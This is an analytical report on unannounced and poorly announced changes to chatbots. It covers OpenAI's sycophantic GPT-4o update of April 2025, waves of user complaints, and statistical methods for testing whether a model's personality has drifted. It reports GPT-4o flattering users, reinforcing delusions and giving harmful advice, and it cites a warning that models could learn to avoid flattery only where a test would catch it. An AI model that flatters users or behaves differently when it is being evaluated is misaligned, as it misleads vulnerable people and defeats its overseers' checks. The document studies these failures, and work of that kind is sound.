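The accounts differ on whether anyone had identified sycophancy as a problem before the launch. Both can be true if OpenAI meant only that sycophancy was not a formal part of the tests, because staff could still have discussed it among themselves. The employees mostly spoke anonymously, while OpenAI had an interest in making the warning sound vague. The risk was already familiar by then. eWeek's *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem* reports that members of the model behaviour team told The Verge in February that they wanted to eliminate "empty praise".

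OpenAI then had to decide whether its testers' subjective remarks were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users who had tried the model, and later said this was "the wrong call". Lambert finds the choice understandable. He estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and thinks researchers are strongly inclined to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling.

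However, the number of good results matters little if hardly any of them bear on whether the model flatters users. A high mathematics score is irrelevant to that question, and user approval is poor evidence that the model doesn't flatter. The testers' remarks were probably the most relevant evidence OpenAI had, and they counted against the launch.

Commercial interest in bringing users back may also have influenced the decision. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH stood out in the trials because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Lambert, however, reports from conversations with people who train model behaviour at several companies that they don't consider user retention at all. These accounts could both be right if the managers who choose among the candidates think about return visits and the people who train the model don't. A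 company can end up with a flattering product simply because managers choose the version that brings people back.

### "Subtle changes" and the missing announcement

In the release note of 25 April, OpenAI described improvements to memory and to problem-solving in science and mathematics. It added that it had made "subtle changes to the way it responds", so that the model was "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". This description did not fit one reported exchange, in which ChatGPT encouraged a user to put $30,000 into a gag gift. "Proactive" may have been accurate in a sense, since the Model Behavior team had reportedly found HH too eager to prolong conversations, and someone who approved of that eagerness could have called it proactive.

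OpenAI knew enough to say in the note that the tone had changed and that some testers had doubts about it. Because the note didn't mention flattery or agreement, the increase in sycophancy counts as a silent change within an announced update, by the same reasoning as for March.

OpenAI nevertheless admitted on 2 May that it "didn't proactively announce" the update. That is puzzling, because Altman had posted about it on the day the rollout finished, and the release note has the same date. The note existed by Saturday, when The Decoder paraphrased it.

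OpenAI probably did not count either of these as an announcement. It listed the lack of information in its release notes as a separate error, so it evidently distinguished an announcement from an entry on a help page that users have to look up. Altman's post reached only people who followed him or read about it, and he did not describe what had changed. OpenAI had done more in March, when it posted a list of improvements on X. "Proactively" might also refer to timing. The rollout began on Thursday and both notices date from Friday, so some users probably used the new version before OpenAI had mentioned it. Either way, the update was not secret, but most people who used ChatGPT that weekend had no particular reason to know about it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user asked for a simple change log before each update and the chance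 to defer or decline it.

OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". It decided how much to tell users by predicting how much they would notice, but its tests did not measure the main change, so the testing failure also left users uninformed. The prediction was doubtful even then, since OpenAI's own testers had been concerned about the change in tone and style.

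### The promises of 2 May

OpenAI's post of 29 April included plans for better training, more evaluations and a choice of default personalities, but no promise to announce updates. On 2 May the company made four commitments that outsiders can at least partly check.

| Commitment | OpenAI's wording | What would show whether OpenAI kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour can block a launch | Treat behaviour issues, including personality, "as blocking concerns", even when A/B tests look good | Reports of launches it stopped or delayed for this reason |
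| Test for sycophancy | "integrating sycophancy evaluations" into the deployment process | Sycophancy results for updated models |
| Give notice of changes | "proactively communicate about the updates", "whether 'subtle' or not" | A notice for every update, including minor ones |
| State known faults | Include "an explanation of known limitations" with incremental updates | Limitations listed in each notice |

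The first of these is the hardest to verify, because companies seldom publicise a model they decided not to release. The second obliges OpenAI to run tests but not to publish the scores. OpenAI worded the third more weakly elsewhere in the same post, saying it would "try to communicate" even subtle changes that could "meaningfully change" how people interact with ChatGPT. That wording would let OpenAI leave out a change it considered unimportant, which is roughly how it had judged the April update. The stronger wording is the fairer standard, because OpenAI used it in its list of process improvements.

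OpenAI also promised to introduce an opt-in "alpha" test in some cases, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and better measure how well models follow the Model Spec. It set no dates or thresholds for these changes, so it would be hard for an outsider to show that it had failed to keep these promises.

OpenAI did not promise to identify each ChatGPT version by a snapshot. Lambert, who had to invent the label "GPT-4o-new" to discuss the April model, wished that OpenAI would give it an official identifier. OpenAI also did not promise to stop rewarding models for thumbs ratings. Mowshowitz (2025) criticised this omission in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*; he would allow the ratings for assessing a model but not as a reward in training. OpenAI defended the signal as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. That is a fair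 point about broken code or a wrong date, but users may also click thumbs-down on a correct answer because they disliked it.

### Did a quick rollback make new procedures unnecessary?

OpenAI acknowledged the fault and withdrew the model within days, which might suggest that its existing process needed little change. Lambert comes close to this view. He says the episode lasted about three and a half days and thinks OpenAI responded very well. Some respected people he knows believe OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose and reversed the change only because of the backlash, but he thinks it was a simple error in training and evaluation. Given how little companies know about their models before release, he finds it somewhat impressive that such errors don't happen more often.

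OpenAI wrote that its tests would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot changes in tone. If users report a fault within a weekend and the company can restore the old model in a day, further checks might delay useful updates for little benefit. Lambert does not make so strong a claim. He also writes that OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it expanded its tests, and that it must now take every change to the model very seriously.

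OpenAI's own testers noticed something wrong before the launch, so the case for leaving the process alone is weak. Faster monitoring after the launch would not have helped with that, but a rule about who can stop a launch might have. Mowshowitz would give the testers a veto, so anyone who wanted to release a model they objected to would first have to persuade them. He accepts that OpenAI's commitment to let qualitative warnings block a launch is at least a form of this.

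The quick response also depended on how extreme HH, the April update, was. Users could hardly miss a model that called a deliberately bad idea genius, but a smaller increase in flattery may last much longer. Goedecke writes in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that people had mocked OpenAI's models for sycophancy for months before the April update made them more sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The rollback returned those users to GG, the previous version.

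By OpenAI's count, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of the update could affect many of them. VentureBeat mentions reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. A rollback does not undo decisions people have already made based on flattering answers, and OpenAI did not estimate how many people had made such decisions.

More testing might not have been enough. Steven Adler (2025), who used to lead tests for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should definitely have tested for sycophancy, but he also asks what such tests would have shown. He told Goldman that a developer who trains a model not to be sycophantic may instead teach it not to be sycophantic "when it’ll be obvious". Such a model could pass a simple test and still flatter users in less obvious ways. That possibility makes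 prompt notice more valuable, because people who know when a model changed can look for faults that the developer's tests missed.

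## What user complaints show, and when they mislead

A wave of user complaints can be a sign of an unannounced update, but not a dependable one. Users suspected a new GPT-4o in August 2024 before OpenAI announced it, and in April 2025 they recognised the model's flattery within a weekend. Similar waves have also followed server faults, and a very large one followed a launch that OpenAI had publicised heavily.

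A user who writes "they've secretly made it colder" is claiming that the model changed, that it became colder, and that the company hid the change. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

### Did it change, how, and did anyone hide it?

Showing that a model changed requires either a statement from the company or answers collected under similar conditions before and after the suspected date. Even a clear difference in the answers doesn't show that the company retrained the model, because a new system prompt, a routing fault or more saved memories can look the same to the user.

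To show that a model became colder, someone has to define coldness and measure it. A user who complains of coldness may be reacting to shorter answers, fewer emoji or more refusals.

User complaints provide almost no evidence that a company concealed an update, because users can report only that they saw no notice. Whether it did depends on what the company published and what it knew. Release notes usually establish what it published, while evidence of what it knew tends to come from employees or the company's own later account.

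### Why users notice what tests miss

Suppose an update makes a model answer badly in one conversation in a thousand. A company that runs 500 test conversations has a 61 percent chance of seeing no bad answers. If 500 million people each have one conversation in a week, about half a million of them will get a bad answer.

Users also have longer conversations than most tests include, and they have them in the chat app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations in which another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. Two conversations could contain nearly the same amount of a behaviour overall but differ greatly in how it developed from turn to turn. The API version of GPT-4o also showed nearly twice as much sycophancy, escalation and other harmful behaviour as the app version, so a developer who tested only through the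 API would have overestimated how much of it app users encountered.

Regular users also have a personal baseline. Someone who has asked for the same kind of weekly summary for months can compare this week's with dozens of others. People who treat ChatGPT as a companion may be especially alert to its manner. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, a study of a Reddit forum, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) found that 6.6 percent of posts about companionship also mentioned a recent decline in quality, compared with 3.0 percent of all posts and 1.0 percent of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy. They suggest that companionship is more sensitive to model updates. These users may also notice changes no more than others do but mind them more.

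### Why users can be wrong

Chatbots choose their words partly at random. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next word and then draws one, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Having many users therefore produces false alarms as well as making rare faults visible. Suppose a model gives a curt answer one time in ten, and a million people each ask it five questions a day. Every day about 8,600 of them will get at least three curt answers, and some will reasonably conclude that the model has changed.

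Users also misjudge changes because a brilliant answer from last month is easier to recall than the ordinary ones around it. During an A/B test, a user in the trial group may correctly notice that ChatGPT has changed but wrongly assume that it has changed for everyone. A friend who tries the same question sees nothing unusual, and if the company abandons the trial, the new version never reaches users outside the group.

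Users' expectations also rise. Dai and colleagues studied 5,568 posts asking for help. Between January 2023 and November 2025, the share asking how to use ChatGPT or seeking guidance fell from 61 to 26 percent, and the share reporting that it was not working as expected rose from 17 to 32 percent. They take this as a sign that users had formed firmer expectations, although more frequent malfunctions would have produced the same shift.

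Finally, people copy each other's complaints. Once people start calling a chatbot "lazy", users may apply the word to a mediocre answer they would otherwise have ignored. A thousand posts written after a popular screenshot amount to far fewer than a thousand independent observations. About half of the daily posts on r/ChatGPT come from people posting there for the first time, so the forum's waves of complaints probably don't come from a few habitual complainers. But first-time posters can also copy complaints they read on the forum before posting.

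### Complaints about quality

Several well-documented waves of user complaints were about the quality of a chatbot's work rather than its personality. They are still useful for judging complaints about personality, because developers investigated them and published their findings.

| Complaint | Subject | Developer's explanation | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 is lazy, late 2023 | Quality | No model update since 11 November | Statement on 8 December |
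| GPT-4o seems different, August 2024 | Mostly quality | New model | Late, by up to about a week |
| GPT-4o flatters, April 2025 | Personality | New training | Brief note that omitted flattery |
| Claude is worse, August 2025 | Quality | Three serving faults | Dated notices in September |
| GPT-5 is cold, August 2025 | Personality | New model | Announced at launch |
| Claude Code is worse, March and April 2026 | Mostly quality | New default, software bug, brevity instruction | One change announced in the product |

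The 2023 case is the least settled. In late November, a user quoted by Digital Trends complained that GPT-4 had declined to convert a file and, when asked for a table, had given only the first three lines. He had seen the unfinished work himself, but he was guessing when he blamed safety training.

On 8 December OpenAI (2023) replied on X to complaints that the model had become lazy, saying that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional". In a follow-up, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduces, OpenAI said it did not mean that the model had changed itself. It said that only some prompts might be producing worse answers, and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice.

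OpenAI's reply did not refute the complaints, because it ruled out only a later update to the model. Users could still have been slowly discovering the effects of the 11 November version, and the reply did not mention the system prompt. But The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* reports that complaints had been running for months and continued with the new GPT-4 Turbo model, so the 11 November version cannot explain them all. Someone replying to OpenAI asked whether users had simply come to expect more or were trying a wider range of tasks. In February 2024 Altman announced that GPT-4 should now be "much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). OpenAI evidently thought it had something to fix, but the announcement does not show that the model had become lazier over time.

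In early August 2025, users began reporting worse answers from Claude. Anthropic at first could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback, but it eventually found three faults in the systems that run the model. From 5 August, it had mistakenly sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long inputs. This affected 0.8 percent of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the figure to 16 percent in the worst hour. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a bug in the software that translates code for Anthropic's chips, disrupted the choice of words in Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly in other models.

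Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation tended to go there too. One person could therefore get poor answers repeatedly while a colleague noticed nothing, and both reports could be accurate. Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to see.

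The users were right that answers had got worse, but the faults were outside the model, and Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. In early August, the only active fault affected less than 1% of Sonnet 4 requests, so many of the first people to complain may have been reacting to ordinary variation rather than to the fault.

By 9 September, five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic had published dates for two of the faults, in notices that Willison (2025) quoted. On 12 September it added the older Claude Opus 3 to the affected models, according to its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025). Even Anthropic had trouble identifying which models were affected. The notice Willison quoted listed Sonnet 4 among the models affected by the second fault, but in its full account of 17 September Anthropic reported that it could not reproduce the chip-software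 bug on that model.

A later wave of complaints concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three product changes and reported that the API was unaffected. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic reduced how much Claude reasoned by default and explained this in a message inside the tool. From 26 March, a bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for more than an hour, which made it forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. It withdrew the instruction four days later, after one of its tests showed a 3 percent drop. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", although the models were not to blame.

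The brevity instruction concerned the model's manner, but it measurably reduced the quality of the work. A charge of concealment would also fit some of these changes better than others. Anthropic had told users about the lower default, and it could not have announced a bug it hadn't found yet.

### How much a surge of complaints should count

Suppose, for illustration, that a company changes its chat model in 10 percent of weeks, and that complaints surge in 80 percent of those weeks and 15 percent of the others. Over 1,000 weeks, complaints would surge in 80 of the 100 weeks with a change and 135 of the 900 weeks without one. Only 80 of the 215 surges would accompany a change, so a surge would imply about a 37 percent chance that the model had changed.

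That is nearly four times the starting figure of 10 percent and a good reason to investigate, but most surges are still false alarms. The result depends heavily on how often the company changes the model. GPT-4o's six listed updates fell within about 37 weeks, so OpenAI made one in about 16 percent of weeks. At that rate, with the same assumptions about complaints, the chance of a change in a week with a surge would be about 50 percent.

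If a trustworthy, dated release note records a change that week, readers don't need to count complaints to know about the change, and can use them to learn how it affected users. They can also set aside complaints from before the rollout, unless the company was already testing the new version on some users. But a note can itself cause complaints, because people who read that a model's tone has changed will look for a difference, and some will find one however small it is.

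The absence of a note is evidence that the model didn't change only if the company usually publishes notes when it does. The table extends the example to complaint surges in weeks with no note, assuming that the company never announces a change it didn't make.

| Share of real changes the company announces | Surges without a note, real change | Surges without a note, no change | Chance of a real change |
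|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 135 | 37% |
| Half | 40 | 135 | 23% |
| 95 percent | 4 | 135 | 3% |

Reliable release notes therefore protect a company from false accusations as well as informing its users. If it announces almost every change, people can reasonably attribute an unexplained surge in complaints to chance or a fault. The calculation assumes that complaints are equally likely after announced and unannounced changes. But a company is more likely to leave out changes it expects nobody to notice, which would make surges after unannounced changes rarer. That expectation can be badly wrong, as OpenAI's was in April 2025.

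### Three years of posts on r/ChatGPT

Dai and colleagues took a much broader view of what users say, collecting 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on r/ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2025. The set excludes deleted posts, very short posts and posts with fewer than two comments. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that finds recurring themes in text without a preset list, to identify 128 themes. They then removed generic themes, themes about images or particular releases, and some others, which left 86. A language model labelled each post three times, and a theme counted as present if at least two of the three attempts found it.

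The researchers plotted each theme's share of posts over time and fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases. They repeated this on 100 random resamplings of the posts and kept a bend if it appeared in at least half of them.

Posts about basic use and speculation about the future declined, as one might expect once the product was no longer new. Posts about emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7 percent in January 2023 to 3.0 percent in November 2025, and posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6 percent to a peak of 3.8 percent in April 2025. Both began rising faster when GPT-4o was released in May 2024. Dai and colleagues also built a monitoring method that would have raised an alert about therapy posts by 29 October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acted on the emotional effects of ChatGPT.

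The study is much less informative about individual updates. The twelve dates include none of GPT-4o's general updates, so the fitted line cannot bend at those updates. Four of the emotional themes peaked in April 2025, the month of the sycophantic update. But OpenAI also released two other models on 16 April, less than two weeks before it began withdrawing the update, and the researchers averaged each theme over 30 days, so their data cannot separate the effects of these events. They acknowledge that the method suits long trends better than brief spikes, and they make no formal causal claims.

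The share of posts reporting a recent drop in quality reached 3.9 percent in November 2023, as complaints about lazy GPT-4 spread, then declined before rising to 5.0 percent in November 2025. This shows that the 2023 complaints went beyond a few well-known accounts on X, but the posts record perceptions and don't establish that GPT-4 had got worse. Reddit users are also younger, more often male and better educated than the general public.

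The monitoring method works better when the dates of changes are public, because its users can restart the statistical tests at a known release and see whether posts change afterwards. They cannot do this for an unannounced update.

### GPT-5 and the loss of warmth

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Over the next week, r/ChatGPT received 4,898 posts. Dai and colleagues put this at about 700 a day, compared with a three-year average of 125. People could tell that the model had changed without these posts.

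The researchers found frustration or hatred towards a product version in 12.2 percent of the posts, dissatisfaction with GPT-4o's removal and the loss of control in 11.3 percent, and missing conversations in 7.6 percent. These complaints appeared in 1,332 posts, some of which contained more than one. At least 406 of those posts (30.5 percent) involved emotional engagement, such as grief or a companion-like relationship with the model. The familiar account of the backlash, that users missed GPT-4o's warmth, therefore describes a large minority of the complaints, while others came from people who had lost old chats or resented losing the choice of model.

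By OpenAI's figures, less than 2 percent of ChatGPT use was of this emotional kind. Dai and colleagues treat the gap between that share and 30.5 percent as some evidence of how much the change affected people. The gap is reasonable evidence of how strongly some users felt, but not of how many felt that way, because people who have lost something they care about are more likely to post.

Kirgis and colleagues provide partial support for these users' complaint that the new model was colder. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the chat app with the same 14 opening messages, and research assistants graded every reply for eight behaviours. GPT-4o showed three times as much sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice per turn as GPT-5. The two graders agreed only moderately, and they presumably knew which model they were grading, since research assistants pasted the messages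 into ChatGPT by hand. However, the main results held when GPT-5 did the grading. The experiment did not measure warmth, but it shows that GPT-5 flattered and encouraged people less in such conversations, which many users could well have felt as coldness.

A charge of secrecy would be weak, because GPT-5 launched under a new name on a definite date, and OpenAI had published its lower sycophancy scores in the system card. But a user who read those scores would not necessarily have expected a familiar companion to sound so different. Dai and colleagues argue from the strength of the reaction that OpenAI had misjudged the effect too, even though Altman wrote a few days after the launch that the company had been "closely tracking" such personal use for about a year. OpenAI soon released an update to make GPT-5 warmer.

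## Testing from outside whether a model's personality has changed

An outsider can test whether a chat model's personality has changed by asking it the same questions on two dates and comparing the answers. Since 2023, researchers have found several large changes in behaviour this way, but they have had much less success establishing the causes.

### The same questions at two dates

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot starts to flatter people more over time. She writes messages in which users describe mediocre plans, and decides before seeing any answers what will count as flattery, such as praise for a quality the plan doesn't have. She sends each message in a new chat, with memory and custom instructions switched off. Months later she sends the same messages again, with the same model selected and the same type of subscription.

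Someone who doesn't know when each answer was collected then grades all the answers in mixed order, because a grader who expects more flattery will probably find it. The grader may still be able to guess the date of an answer full of emoji. If a language model does the grading, it should be a dated snapshot, or the grader could change along with the model under test. The tester should also save the full text of the first set of answers, in case the provider withdraws the old version.

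Say she collects 200 independent answers at each date, and the share containing flattery rises from 20 to 30 percent. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance if she repeated the whole test, is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 200 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 0.043,

or 4.3 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, here from 1.6 to 18.4 points. It excludes zero, so the rise stands out from sampling noise. A rise from 20 to 25 percent does not.

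| Flattery at the two dates | Answers at each date | Difference in points, with 95% interval | Stands out from noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 200, independent | 10 (1.6 to 18.4) | Yes |
| 20% and 25% | 200, independent | 5 (−3.2 to 13.2) | No |
| 20% and 25% | 1,100, independent | 5 (1.5 to 8.5) | Yes |
| 20% and 30% | 200, with overlapping questions | 10 (−4.6 to 24.6) | No |

The last row assumes that many of the 200 answers respond to rewordings of the same few questions. Such answers tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of answers to different questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found that this resemblance multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, the figure used in the table. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore write more questions before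 collecting more answers to each.

A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that the model stayed the same. If the true rate of a trait rose from 20 to 30 percent, a test with 200 independent answers at each date would miss the rise more than a third of the time. Testing many traits at once raises the risk of finding a change that didn't happen. With eight unrelated traits, each tested at the usual 5 percent level, the chance of at least one such false positive is about one in three.

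### Comparing a model with itself

The formula above accounts only for randomness in sampling answers. A tester can measure how much the whole procedure varies by running it twice on an unchanged model. Kaplan calls this a null test, since the true difference is zero.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran a simple test of this kind in their commonly cited 2023 study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the API, so they already knew there were two versions and were testing how they differed. GPT-3.5 changed 27 percent of its answers to 1,506 multiple-choice opinion poll questions between March and June. When they ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice, its answers differed on 2.8 percent of the questions for March and 7.0 percent for June, so chance accounts for only a small part of the 27 percent.

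Users would more readily call GPT-4's shift a change of personality. It answered 97.6 percent of the opinion questions in March and 22.1 percent in June, in one case explaining that as an AI it had no personal opinions. Its replies to sensitive questions also shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it refused more curtly.

Some of the shifts Chen and colleagues measured were arguably changes of format. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed a set of tests fell from 52 to 10 percent because the June version had begun to surround its code with marks that chat apps use for display, which the testing site rejected. With the extra text removed, the share instead rose from 52 to 70 percent. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent, mainly because the June version skipped the reasoning and called almost every number composite.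 Half the numbers were prime, so a model could score 50 percent by calling every number composite.

Chen and colleagues reported changes in how GPT-4 formatted code. These changes mattered to anyone whose software expected plain code, but they do not show that GPT-4 had become a worse programmer. Personality tests can mislead in the same way. If a grader treats exclamation marks as enthusiasm, a model that starts using more of them will seem warmer.

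In a preprint of October 2026, Kaplan tries more thoroughly to establish what such a test can detect. He studies "disposition", meaning stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human oversight. For one of these, self-interest, he wrote 30 questions about whether a model would turn down resources or powers it didn't need, and used six wordings of each. A separate model classified the answers.

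For the null test, each of 40 model versions and settings answered every question twice. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, but the differences largely cancelled out, averaging 0.6 points. The 95 percent interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan then checked the test against changes of known size. He trained copies of a model on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers, which he calls the dose. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, higher doses produced larger drops in the share of acceptable answers about self-interest. Compared with a copy trained only on good advice, that share fell by about 5 points at a dose of 25 percent, 15 points at 50 percent, 30 at 75 percent and 43 at 100 percent.

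Finally, Kaplan stated a detection limit of 2.8 standard errors, the smallest change that the test would detect 80 percent of the time. The limit was about 3 points for one model with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points in other comparisons on the same questions. By the same rule, the flattery test with 200 independent answers has a limit of about 12 points. Halving the limit takes four times as many questions. A better grader would have lowered Kaplan's limit only a little, because most of the noise came from the models' own variability.

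Two of his findings complicate testing a commercial chatbot. The same unmodified model gave readings up to about 3 points apart on different servers, so a null test run in one sitting can understate the noise between two dates. The reasoning setting had a much larger effect. At the 75 percent dose, the drift fell from 30 points to about 1 when the model reasoned before answering. In an app with a router, a tester may not know whether a fast model or a reasoning model produced each answer.

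Kaplan used two small open models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and caused the drift himself by training them. He did not test provider updates, and his questions did not cover warmth or flattery, so his detection limits do not apply to ChatGPT. Outsiders can copy the null test, but they can't retrain a closed model by controlled amounts. They could approximate this roughly by instructing the API model to flatter slightly more and checking whether their test detects the difference.

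### Long conversations and disagreeing graders

Tests that ask single questions miss behaviour that builds up over a conversation, so Kirgis and colleagues used conversations of 20 turns. Of their 14 opening messages, five suggested mania or psychosis, five concerned conspiracies, and the rest explored topics such as AI consciousness. They sent each message to GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in the ChatGPT app and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations. Kimi K2, an open model, played the user and was instructed to be very trusting. The app tests used new paid accounts and temporary chats so that one conversation could not affect the next.

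Two research assistants and a dated snapshot of GPT-5 graded every reply for four negative behaviours, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four positive ones, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help. They gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3. A reply could contain several instances, so the average total per reply could exceed 3.

In the app, GPT-4o averaged 7.40 for negative behaviours and GPT-5 averaged 2.26. Sycophancy fell less sharply, from 1.66 to 0.78, and GPT-5 was still more likely to flatter the user than to push back. Based on the published figures, both gaps are about three standard errors or more, so chance is unlikely to explain them, even with only 14 conversations per model.

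The graders' agreement is the weaker part of the study. Across the eight behaviours, the two research assistants' scores had a correlation of 0.41, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It was 0.68 for suggesting outside help but only 0.21 for sycophancy and 0.09 for harmful advice. Often both noticed the same passage but labelled it differently, for instance one as escalation and the other as reinforcing a delusion. Their totals for all positive or all negative behaviours agreed better, at 0.52. Each assistant also agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other assistant.

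Random disagreement among graders makes a difference between models harder to detect but doesn't create one. It also limits how precisely anyone can interpret the results. Sycophancy, the trait most relevant to personality, was one of the hardest to grade consistently. Kirgis and colleagues suggest more training for graders and a shorter list of behaviours that don't overlap.

Only the opening message was the same for both models. Kimi K2 wrote each later message in response to the previous answer, so a small early difference could send the two conversations in different directions. The method is realistic in that real delusional spirals may develop the same way, but it is hard to tell how much of the final difference came from the model and how much from the course of the conversation.

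*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by replaying 589 excerpts from the real chats of 18 people who had reported psychological harm. At each turn the model under test wrote one reply, which a grader scored. The next turn continued from the original transcript, so every model saw the same messages. This method is better for detecting change, although it cannot show how a model's own replies would have altered the conversation. The length of the history also has to stay the same between tests. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent.

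Someone who saves ChatGPT's most flattering answers and repeats the questions a month later will probably see less flattery, even if the model hasn't changed. In *DelusionEval*'s original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o, 62.2 percent of the graded replies were sycophantic. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, the figure was 35.5 percent. They had expected a drop because they had picked the excerpts for their harmful replies.

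### Differences between the app and the API

Most researchers test through the API because they can automate it. Pasting messages into an app by hand is slow, and the 28 app conversations in Kirgis and colleagues' study took 560 turns. Kirgis and colleagues expected the API and the app to give similar results because OpenAI described the API aliases they used, chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest, as following the models in ChatGPT.

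The API and app versions of GPT-4o scored very differently. The API version scored higher for negative behaviours, and the app version scored 40 times as high for suggesting outside help. For GPT-5, the API version behaved slightly better, but the published standard errors are too large to rule out chance.

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, found gaps in both directions in a much narrower test. They asked models from four companies to rate the scientific reliability of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement starts from accepted ideas about altruism among relatives and extends them to the unsupported claim that migration erodes a population's genetic integrity. Every model correctly rated the two control statements, one well established and one long refuted.

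| Model and date | Measure | Through the API | In the app or on the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, October 2025 (Kirgis and colleagues) | Negative behaviours per turn | 12.70 | 7.40 |
| GPT-5, October 2025 (Kirgis and colleagues) | Negative behaviours per turn | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| GPT-4.1, November 2025 (Scarso and colleagues) | Rating of the unsupported claim | 34.7 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, February 2026 (Scarso and colleagues) | Rating of the unsupported claim | 15.0 | 35.7 |
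| Grok 4.1 Fast, February 2026 (Scarso and colleagues) | Rating of the unsupported claim | 75.0 | 5.5 |

The gap between API and website results has no fixed direction, so researchers cannot correct an API result by adding or subtracting a standard amount. Some of the gap may come from test settings. Scarso and colleagues set the API's temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero, but could not do the same on the websites.

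The Grok figure in the last row also needs careful interpretation. On the website, 13 of 15 answers were 0 and the other two were 40 and 42, giving an average of 5.5. The researchers think the zeros indicate a breakdown rather than a judgement, because in one reply the model gave 40 and then added a 0. A tester who recorded only the average would have reported that Grok firmly rejected the claim.

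Sometimes the website and the API differ in whether the model gives a score at all, not just in the score it gives. On the website, Claude Opus 4.1 refused all 15 times to rate the statement, on the grounds that a score would lend it scientific credibility. Through the API, it answered 25 every time. A researcher using only the API would have been wrong about how the model handled this question for the public.

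### GPT-5's reversal between August and October 2025

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results with SpiralBench results for the same two aliases from mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's launch. SpiralBench is a public benchmark by Samuel Paech, one of their co-authors. In August, gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In early October, positive behaviour outweighed negative by a similar factor, so the change was towards safer behaviour.

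The two runs are fairly comparable. Kirgis and colleagues based their test on SpiralBench, used the same instructions for the simulated user, and limited the August results to the 14 opening messages in their own test. The comparison uses GPT-5's grades at both dates. GPT-4o's API results barely moved, but they probably would have shifted too if a change in the grader or the simulated user had caused the reversal.

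The October results call for some caution, partly because the tests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers. Scarso and colleagues stopped using it after finding scores up to 10 points out of 100 away from those they got directly. A difference of that size could hardly explain a reversal in a model's behaviour, but it shows that the route can affect scores. The size of the reversal also depends on the grader. According to the research assistants, positive behaviours in October outweighed negative ones by only about 2.6 to 1.

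OpenAI's update of 3 October 2025, which introduced a new version of GPT-5 Instant for sensitive conversations, could explain at least part of the reversal. The routing rule announced with the update probably did not affect the API, but the new version could have reached the API through the alias. The October scores fit this explanation because the API model's most common positive behaviours were calming the user, suggesting outside help and steering towards safer topics, as one would expect from training on conversations with distressed people.

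The timing of the change is uncertain, because Kirgis and colleagues date their tests only to early October and OpenAI could have changed the model behind the alias at any point after mid-August. Their timeline of ChatGPT's development in 2025 omits the 3 October update. They write that behaviour changed although the "version" stayed the same, but only the alias is known to have stayed the same. Their result strongly suggests that the model changed, but it does little to show that OpenAI concealed this, because the company had announced an update that might explain it.

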